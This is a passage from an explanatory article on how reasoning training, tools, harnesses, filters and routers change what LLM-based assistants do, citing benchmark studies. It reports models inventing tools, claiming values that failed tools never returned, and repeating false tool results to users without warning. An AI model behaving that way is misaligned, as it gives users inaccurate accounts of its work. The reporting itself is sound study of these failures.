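| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary and R1-trained | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary and R1-trained | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507), ordinary and reasoning | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
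| Qwen3-235B (2507), ordinary and reasoning | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, ordinary and reasoning | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All 16 comparisons went in the same direction, which would be very unlikely by chance, but some of the differences are small. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B amounts to about four more questions out of 296. Switching Qwen3's thinking mode on or off is the cleanest comparison, because the weights stay the same. The models in each of the other pairs were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the only difference between them.

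A fourth experiment tried to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general. Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training with the same data and rewards, but without requiring a reasoning trace. The hallucination rate with no tools rose only to 41.4%, compared with 90.2% when the model had to reason first. However, the model trained without traces also learned less, reaching a reward of 0.28 instead of 0.45, so some of the difference in hallucination may come from how thoroughly each model learned to use tools.

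The researchers also tested whether training with traces had made the model worse at following instructions in general. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, while its score on a tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer relying on these three tests would have concluded that the model had improved at using tools and missed the rise in invented tool use.

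Changes in the model's internal activity did not establish the cause of the tool hallucination. After the mathematics training, this activity had changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems. After the tool training, it had changed by similar amounts on both, although tool hallucination had risen sharply.

Telling the tool-trained model to use only the tools provided lowered its hallucination rate when it had no tools only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the reward from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Two remedies are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the corrected model still earned a higher reward than the original model's 0.22, though it also hallucinated more.

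The effect persists in the newer models, but they hallucinate much less often. Kimi K2's reasoning version invented a tool in 4.4% of cases where none was available, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B before any reasoning training. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ in the strongest models of late 2026.

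## What tools and the surrounding software change

When the shop's assistant looks up a purchase date, the model does some of the steps and other software does the rest, and any step can go wrong.

### One tool call, step by step

| Step | In the headphones case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness puts a tool description in the context | "Looks up an order by its number" | The description is vague, outdated or irrelevant |
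| The model writes a call or answers without one | It calls the lookup | It guesses the date, or calls a tool that doesn't exist |
| The model writes the arguments | The order number | It swaps two digits |
| Software runs the call | A search of the shop's database | The database is down, or returns the wrong row |
| The harness adds the result to the context | "Bought 26 October" | It cuts off a long result, or marks an empty one as a success |
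| The model uses the result | It compares 40 days with the 60-day limit | It misreads the date, ignores it or accepts a wrong one |

If each step went right 99% of the time and nothing corrected mistakes, the whole call would succeed about 94% of the time. Models do correct some mistakes, especially those that produce an error message. For example, if an order number matches no order, the model can check it and try again. But if the number belongs to somebody else's order, the lookup returns a normal date and no error message to alert the model.

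In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks in realistic software, models that caused more errors when running tools were not significantly less successful overall, perhaps because the error messages helped them learn how the tools worked. Most models still did worse in runs that contained an error than in runs without one. Leading models rarely called tools that did not exist.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models. When a tool reported an error, the models recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the normal format, they did so in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none.

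A model may also make up a value that a tool failed to supply. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 tasks in which the model had to call a tool that returned nothing usable. When the result had the status "error", the models never claimed a value that the tool had not returned. When the status was "ok" but the value was, for example, empty, cut off or corrupted, they claimed such a value in up to 45.3% of cases. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed. A developer could probably prevent many of these made-up values without changing the model, by having the harness mark empty or damaged results as errors.

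That check would miss a wrong value that looks normal. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a data tool that returns a plausible sales figure but attaches it to the wrong store, even though the source table pairs them correctly.

### How a calculator and a web search change the errors

Suppose a customer returns three items that cost £24.99 each before a 10% discount. The assistant might multiply incorrectly on its own. A calculator makes the arithmetic reliable, but the assistant still has to enter the right calculation. If it enters 3 × 24.99 and forgets the discount, the calculator correctly returns 74.97, and the customer is refunded £7.50 too much.

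Web search makes a model's knowledge cut-off matter less. A model whose training data ended before the 2026 World Cup final can look up the new champion, but its answer then depends on the query it writes, the pages the search engine returns and whether those pages are right and up to date. An old article could lead it to name Argentina, the 2022 champion.

Tools that work correctly can make a model much more accurate. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 14 models without tools averaged 54.7% on 418 factual questions, many with answers that change over time, and 85.3% on 300 arithmetic problems. On a separate set of 54 tasks that required both finding a fact and calculating with it, six models averaged over 98% when their tools returned correct results.

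Search helps much less when it misses the relevant passage. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about company annual reports, some more than 700 pages long. The search software gave every model the same five passages for each question. Average accuracy was 77.9% when the passages contained enough information and 12.0% when they did not. The questions for which the search failed may also have been harder, but missing information accounted for almost half of all failures.

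Whether a fallible tool improves accuracy depends on how often it is right and how well the model copes when it is wrong:

accuracy with tool = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Whether a tool improves a model's accuracy depends on how often the tool's result is right and how accurate the model is with right and wrong results. Suppose a model solves 85% of problems alone, 98% with a correct result and 60% with a wrong one. The tool then helps only if its result is right more than about 66% of the time. A calculator is easily that reliable, but a search for an obscure fact may not be.

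### What models do with wrong results

Yang and colleagues measured how models respond when a tool returns wrong information. For each factual question, they chose a false answer and had another model rewrite the search results to fit it. Searches for the German chancellor, for instance, returned pages naming Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the post. For arithmetic, they changed the numbers in a program's output by between 1% and 100%, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. They also tested document summaries written by another model, in which they had replaced one main claim with a false one.

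| Tool | Average accuracy without the tool | Repeated the false result | Repeated it when able to answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models answered correctly without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, when given altered search results. Less believable errors had less effect, though models still gave an unrelated answer from the results, such as "11" for a question about the chancellor, 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated plausible false answers from the search results about half the time.

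Models sometimes repeated a false result they were given, even on problems they could solve alone. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems alone, but repeated the false result on 60.2% of those it could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B had almost the same accuracy alone, but repeated the false result on only 4.7% of the problems it could solve. Models accepted wrong numbers much more often when they came from a code tool than when the same numbers came from the user.

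Models are right to defer to a search engine to some extent, because their stored knowledge goes out of date. The tests were also harsh, since further searches would return the same false answer and rerunning the program would repeat the same distortion. Real search results disagree more often, so these rates do not show how often ordinary searches mislead models. But arithmetic doesn't go out of date, and in some reasoning traces the model questioned the result or even stated the correct value before giving the user the false one. Models rarely warned the user about the conflict.

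Models also sometimes trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined cases in which a mathematics tool was right but the model kept its own wrong answer. These cases made up at least 15% of errors in each of 16 combinations of model and test, so teaching models to distrust tools in general would make some answers worse.

Yang and colleagues had more success with telling models to verify results. The models then accepted fewer false results from all three tools, and their accuracy with correct results barely changed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, however, asking for a check after every call did not close the gap between reported errors and wrong values. Checking seems to help but not solve the problem, and it works best when the model has a second source to check against.

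### What the harness controls

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The agents differ widely in what the language model receives and what it can do.

The first difference is how the relevant code gets into the context. Eight of the agents give the model general search commands and let it find the right files. Aider lets the user choose the files and adds a map of the code, which it builds with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. If an important file is missing from the context, the cause may be the model's search, the user's choice or the harness's ranking.

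The number of tools ranges from none in Aider, where the model writes its edits as text, to 37 in Moatless Tools, which typically offers about 15 in a session. More tools do not necessarily give the model more abilities. mini-swe-agent has one tool, a command shell, which the model can use to read, search, edit and run code. Prometheus offers different tools at different stages, so the model can run commands only when it is verifying a bug fix.

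A harness can also return a tool result that does not describe what happened. In one mode of Agentless, the model calls an editing tool and receives the message "File is successfully edited" whatever it wrote. The harness extracts and applies the edits later, so the model never sees whether they worked.

The agents handle long histories differently. mini-swe-agent keeps everything and crashes when the context window is full. SWE-agent can drop all tool results except the first and the most recent ones. OpenCode first trims tool results older than the latest 40,000 tokens, and uses a model to write a summary only if that is not enough. Gemini CLI makes an extra model call after summarising to check whether important information was lost.

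Most of the agents stop when the model signals that it has finished or when a budget runs out. AutoCodeRover limits its search for relevant code to 15 rounds. Aider runs tests after an edit and returns any failures to the model, up to a fixed number of times. Agentless has no such loop. By default it generates 20 candidate fixes separately and chooses one by majority vote.

Rombaut did not measure performance, so the comparison shows how much harnesses vary but not which designs work best. Testing a design choice requires keeping the model fixed and changing only that choice.

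### An instruction to stop and report difficulties

Rodionov ran such a test in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). The agent was Codex with a short controller script that sent it prompts and resumed the conversation if it stopped early. The main benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with a human reference.

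The two versions of the agent had identical code and tools but different instructions. The ordinary version had the instruction "Continue working until you have completed your task." In the other version, Codex was to continue only while it could proceed confidently, and to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action" if it met a problem or became unsure.

The "me" in that instruction was the script, which could not respond to reports. It only reminded Codex of the goal, suggested rereading the game description if necessary, and told it to continue. The ordinary version received the same reminder if it stopped early, but its instruction encouraged it to keep going.

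The new instruction raised the average score in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort, by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points. The table gives scores as percentages, with token use in brackets, in millions of tokens weighted roughly by price.

| Model and effort | Ordinary | Stop and report | With scripted reset | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
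| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

Rodionov had earlier designed the specialised agent for these games. It sorted its observations by level and attempt, and required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked. It had no extra rules or solutions. The general agent could have organised its files in the same way, but nothing required it to.

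Rodionov moved one rule from the prompt into code to find out what made the difference. When a game is over, the player must send a reset command to try the level again. The general agent's description of the game already included this rule, along with advice against resetting at other times because every reset counts as an action. In the new version, the prompt told Codex to report that the game was over and forbade it to reset, and the script sent the command instead. This change closed about 34–60% of the gap between the stop-and-report version and the specialised agent.

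The agent therefore had the reset rule all along but did not use it as well as the script did. A rule in the prompt makes the right action more likely, while the script performs it every time Codex returns control after a lost game. But the script is less flexible. A capable agent might save actions by abandoning a hopeless attempt early, which the new version doesn't allow.

In a test with AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with hidden walls, having relevant information also did not guarantee that agents could use it. Some agents first played seven tutorial mazes with open maps. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's average score on the later maze in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. They helped GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort. The tutorials also lengthened the context, which may have made the important details harder to use.

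Extra computation could explain some of the gains on ARC-AGI-3. In every row of the table, the versions with higher scores also cost more, and the scripted reset tripled the cost for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Writing a report may prompt the model to reason more just when it is stuck. Success can also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to play. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, the stop-and-report instruction added 6.5 points for only about 2% more cost, so total computation probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Rodionov did not compare the versions at equal cost and does not claim to separate better use of information from extra or better-timed reasoning.

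The benefit varied across other tasks. Stopping to report raised the average maze score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and lowered it by 0.20 in the other. The maze scores are a useful check because Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use them to choose it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points. Each average came from only two or three runs of the full set, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

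### Filters and routers

Filters, which can block or replace a request or an answer, and routers, which choose the model, change what users see without altering any model's context or weights. For any answer y other than the filter's own message,

p(user sees y) = p(filter passes y) × Σ p(router picks m) × p(y | context; model m)

The sum covers every model m the router can choose. Suppose the shop's router sends 70% of questions to a small model that is right 80% of the time, and the rest to a larger one that is right 95% of the time. Customers would get a correct answer 84.5% of the time. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of the correct answers, that share would fall to 82.8%, although neither model had changed.

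Ten of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut studied use more than one model, mainly to save money. Aider, for example, can use a cheaper model to write summaries. Codex CLI uses a second model to rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and blocks calls that score above 80.

Spörer's study of annual reports includes an unusually clear example of a filter's effect. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when Spörer used the official service of its developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot through another company's service. Eight of the questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about the video game company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

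### DeepSeek R1 online and as a download

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so people could run the model themselves instead of only through the company's app and website. According to the China Media Project, a research group, experts found that R1, when run on an ordinary computer, answered questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan that it refused on DeepSeek's website. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor prompts and answers in the official app and can interrupt or overwrite a reply.

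The censorship was in the model as well as the filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the model itself with 30 questions on each of 96 topics that are sensitive in China. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer favourable to China. R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the topics and to more than 90% of the questions on 86.

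Outright refusals were rare, which helps reconcile these results with the early reports. In a larger collection of about 10,000 censored answers, only 2.7% were refusals, and the rest were stock answers. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. A user could easily count that as an answer, especially after getting a refusal on the website. But R1 also refused a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, so its weights did produce some refusals.

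The language of the question affected how often R1 censored it. Naseh and colleagues chose the questions in the larger collection because R1 censored all of them in English. When they translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but 61.2% in Farsi. Because the questions were selected for triggering censorship, these high rates do not show how R1 treats Chinese politics in general.

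In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) reached the model a third way, through DeepSeek's programming interface, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics. The service blocked four requests with the error "Content Exists Risk" and returned eight blank replies. In another 72 cases, the reasoning trace mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. The four errors clearly came from a filter, but the 72 evasive answers could have come from the weights or from software that altered the output. The keyword test would miss an answer that named the topic and then repeated the official line, which may be why Qiu and colleagues found much less censorship than Naseh and colleagues.

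A US government evaluation also points to the weights as the cause. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1 and two later DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the weights ran locally, so DeepSeek's own filters could not have caused the difference.

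R1's political answers therefore had at least two sources, DeepSeek's filters and the model's weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a provider's filters affect only its own service, while restrictions in the weights are in every copy of the model. A company that downloads R1 avoids DeepSeek's filters, but it has to change the weights or the context to alter the model's tendency to refuse or repeat the official line.

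## Measuring how much each layer contributes

When the shop's assistant answers a question correctly, the model, the returns page and the order lookup have all contributed. A developer with a limited budget may want to know which of them to improve. An ablation removes one part and measures how much worse the system performs. The Shapley value averages what a part adds to performance over every order in which the parts could be added. A variance share is the fraction of the variation in scores across many systems that is attributed to one part. These measures can give quite different results for the same system.

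### Ablation and the Shapley value

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on questions about returns, with and without the returns page and the lookup, and gets these invented results:

| | Without the lookup | With the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 30% | 35% |
| With the page | 40% | 95% |

Each part helps little alone, because most of the questions need both the returns limit and the purchase date. Removing the page from the full system costs 60 percentage points, and removing the lookup costs 55. Those losses add up to 115 points, although the two parts together raised accuracy by only 65. The ablations count the benefit of combining the parts twice. That benefit is the interaction:

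interaction = 95 − 40 − 35 + 30 = 50 points

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. The page contributes 10 points if the developer adds it first and 60 if the developer adds it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The lookup contributes 5 points if added first and 55 if added second, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the full gain of 65 because each value is what that part contributes alone plus half of the interaction.

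For any number of parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = average over all orders of [score once i joins − score just before i joins]

Five parts have 120 possible orders but only 32 combinations, so a researcher needs 32 scores. Every further part doubles that number.

Ablation has the opposite problem when parts duplicate each other. Suppose the system prompt and the returns page both state the 60-day limit, and accuracy is 95% with either or both but 30% with neither. Removing only one changes nothing, so ablating each separately would make it seem that neither matters. The Shapley value splits the 65-point gain equally, giving each 32.5 points. Ablation is still the right measure for a developer who wants to know whether it is safe to delete the page from the current system, because the Shapley value also averages over combinations of parts that nobody intends to run.

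### Variance shares

To compare models with harnesses, researchers run several models in several harnesses and split each score into parts. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, uses a split of this kind:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between reruns

Suppose a small model scores 50% in harness A and 60% in harness B, while a large model scores 80% and 90%. The overall average is 70%. The models average 55% and 85%, each 15 points from the overall average, and the harnesses average 65% and 75%, each 5 points from it. Variance depends on squared differences, so the choice of model accounts for 225 / (225 + 25), or 90%, of the variance, and the choice of harness accounts for 10%.

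If we replace the small model with one that scores 76% and 86%, harness B still adds exactly 10 points, but the models' averages are only 2 points from the overall average. The harness's share is now 25 / (4 + 25), or 86%, and it has changed only because the models being compared are more alike. A share therefore describes a particular set of models and harnesses, and a model share of 90% doesn't mean that the model produces 90% of the score.

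The harness's measured share also depends on whether a study counts interactions between harness and model. If harness B adds 20 points to one model and takes 20 from another, its average effect is zero, although the choice of harness matters a great deal for both. For this reason, *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the harness's share. Studies that leave it out can report a much smaller share from the same scores.

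### All 32 combinations of five agent parts

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five common agent parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each part was a short block of text in the system prompt. For example, the planning block told the model to plan its search before each action, and the reflection block told it to check whether it had learned anything useful. The tools block described commands for searching and looking up keywords.

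The main test used Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every combination with tools scored at least 0.142, and no combination without them scored above 0.099.

The table compares three measures of each part's contribution. The Shapley values are Liu's, and the other columns follow from the 32 published scores.

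| Part | Added to an agent with no parts | Contribution to the full agent (ablation) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Tools contribute the most on every measure, but the other parts are harder to judge. Memory helped an agent that had no other parts but harmed the full agent. Planning would have seemed harmless in an ablation of the full agent, but it lowered the score in most other combinations.

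Liu reports that tools account for 70% of the total Shapley value. That total adds absolute values, so the harm from planning and memory makes it larger. Tools account for about 108% of the net gain from all five parts, because the other four together lowered the score.

Liu repeated 11 of the combinations that included tools ten times each. Tools alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full agent with all five parts, and scored higher in eight of the ten repeats. Six of the ten larger combinations did significantly worse than tools alone, while the other four did not differ significantly. The gap also changed when the blocks were reworded. In three paraphrased versions, tools alone beat the full agent by 3%, 20% and 13%.

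The tools block also contained the command for submitting a final answer. An agent without that block had no proper way to submit an answer, so part of the tools' large value comes from the submission format rather than from searching.

A formula that adds a fixed amount for each part present, with no interactions between parts, explains 91.6% of the variance in the scores, although Liu emphasises interactions. Adding terms for every pair of parts made predictions of left-out combinations worse. However, the presence or absence of tools explains about 86% of the variance on its own, so a formula could fit well by getting that one effect right and still miss most of what happens among the other four parts.

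But the evidence for those smaller interactions is weak. In the first run, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when added to planning, tools and reflection. Over ten repeats, the drop when it was added to tools alone was only 0.018, which could easily be chance. Liu also describes a three-way benefit from combining tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but the 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls the result exploratory.

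The best combination depended on the task. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection scored 43%, compared with 24% for all five parts and 22% for tools alone. These figures come from one run of 100 questions, and the 95% interval for the best score is 33% to 53%. An earlier study, *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), also found that the most valuable part changed with the task. Reasoning and planning mattered most in online shopping, while the module that carries out actions mattered most in mathematics.

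Extra parts hurt stronger models less. The 70-billion-weight Llama scored 0.369 with tools alone, 0.372 with all five parts and 0.441 with the best combination, again in a single run. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five parts. Liu suggests that more capable models can cope with redundant instructions. This would fit with Anthropic removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models without a measured loss. But Haiku's scores could also be close because of a shared limit, such as the four steps allowed for each question.

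### When the harness explains 1.5%

A much larger study seems to contradict the idea that an agent's parts matter so much. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. The tasks included identifying unknown ions through simulated chemistry experiments and working out a hidden network of resistors from measurements. The researchers combined GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b with two harnesses. They also tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions, and used the results to predict how often the agents would succeed.

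In the statistical model that predicted best, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%. The harness accounted for 1.5%, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

Both harnesses offered the same tools, used a simple running history and set the same step limits. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, while in the other it writes calls in a structured format that the provider's software reads. The 1.5% is therefore mainly the average effect of this difference in format. It does not conflict with Liu's result, because Liu compared agents with and without tools, which is a far bigger change.

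Even the difference in format greatly changed one model's scores. Averaged over the study's 17 combinations of domain and task breadth, gpt-oss-120b scored about 4% with ReAct and 32% with structured calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 53% and 49%. On a task that involved placing a molecule on a crystal surface, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% in one harness and 100% in the other, and Claude scored 100% in both.

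The variance share hides this because the chosen statistical model has a single harness effect for all three language models, with no term for a harness that suits one better than another. Malformed output probably explains much of gpt-oss-120b's trouble. The model produced errors such as invalid tool arguments or missing closing tags in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude. Many harnesses repair or retry such calls, but Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately added no software to do so. A different harness might therefore have raised gpt-oss-120b's scores considerably with the same weights.

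The paper concludes that improving the harness alone cannot fix how these agents reason. Its comparison can't establish this, because it left out planners, summaries, retrieval and teams of agents. In a separate, more relevant experiment, the researchers placed steps from an earlier successful run in the agent's context and let it continue. In the machine-learning tasks, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In chemical analysis and in working out molecular structures from spectra, the agent improved only when it received almost the whole solution. Extra context helped much more with routine procedures than with forming and testing hypotheses.

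### Harness differences on coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass hidden tests. Many teams have submitted the same model in different harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, collects their results. The table leaves out scores from model developers' own private harnesses.

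| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 77.6% (OpenHands) |

The spread appears to narrow as models improve, but the survey says this was not a controlled experiment, and the rows mix model versions as well as harnesses. The 33.6% entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated June 2024, the date of the model's first version, while the survey says the others use the October version where the source specifies one. Without that entry, the range is only 49.0% to 53.6%. In the last row, the lowest score is for Opus 4 and the two higher ones are for Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands.

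*Beyond the Model* (2026) provides better evidence of narrowing. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the advantage of the feature-rich harness OpenCode over the minimal mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points with its successor, Qwen3.7-Max. But the spread has not narrowed everywhere. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the survey found 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Such a gap tends to grow as more harnesses are tried, even if all are equally good, because it compares the luckiest result with the unluckiest.

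*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a more controlled comparison, which changed only the harness and kept the weights, sampling settings and tasks the same. DeepSeek ran each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times.

| Harness | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
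| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, code-based tool calls | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The two harnesses with the best results on both tests each give the model a single tool, a command shell. DeepSeek's standard configuration, with 26 tools, did worse. Scores on DeepSWE varied by 8.7 points across harnesses, enough to change a ranking. With mini-SWE, the model came just ahead of Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%), but its score in Claude Code would have put it behind both. The previous version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 54.4%, so changing the model still made a bigger difference than changing the harness. DeepSeek suggests that training with many kinds of tools and formats made the newer model less dependent on any particular harness.

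Agents can also get different results when rerun without any change to the setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used reruns to judge whether differences between harnesses were real. The study ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with the same settings. On the 45 hardest tasks in the set, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same system altered the same share. With so few tasks, a true difference of about 12 points would be statistically significant only half the time.

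Small tests can make a harness look far more important than it is. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on retail customer-service tasks ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% across four harnesses. The gap was only four tasks out of 15, and the researchers ran each task once.

Liu and Han did find some real harness effects, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower on a larger set of 445 tasks, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but in DeepSeek's own comparison, which used different tasks, OpenCode scored almost 9 points lower. Neither result shows which harness is better in general.

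A harness makes a larger difference when it removes a specific obstacle. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited agents to a context window of 20,480 tokens, which long tool results quickly filled. Shortening older results and intervening when the agent repeated itself or stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger window, the same change would have less to fix. In Rodionov's experiment with puzzle games, an instruction to stop and report difficulties helped some models more than others.

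### Why the estimates differ

Liu's weakest agents had no tools, so that study covered a very wide range of harnesses. It calculated Shapley values for one model at a time, so they don't measure the effect of changing the model. Ríos-García and colleagues instead compared very unequal models in two similar harnesses, which tends to make the model's share large.

When the models are closer in performance, the harness can matter more than the choice of model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points out of 100. Changing the model within the same harness changed the score by only 5.1 or 6.0 points.

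Estimates of these shares can differ even on the same leaderboard. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a team runs its own model only in its own harness, the data can't show which of the two produced a high score.

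Bulut then kept only 35 runs, so that every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. The shares changed to 81% for the model, 14% for the harness and 5% for the pairing. These figures are still uncertain because they cover only ten models and ten harnesses, and the interval for the harness share runs from 2% to 39%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly found that its estimate of the harness effect, based on data from several benchmarks, was unstable because most harnesses appeared in only one benchmark.

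Bulut also tested whether these effects could predict new results. For 36 runs that paired a familiar model with a familiar harness for the first time, the predictions missed by an average of 7.4 points. Using the average of the same model's other runs did about as well, missing by 7.2 points. Knowing the harness did not improve the predictions on average, but the harness clearly mattered in some cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's agent, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, compared with the 38–39% it scored in two other harnesses.

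A variance share from somebody else's benchmark is therefore of little use to a shop choosing between two models and two harnesses. Testing all four combinations on its own customers' questions, more than once each, would show how many points separate its options.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The weights had not changed, and developers who used the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

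| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
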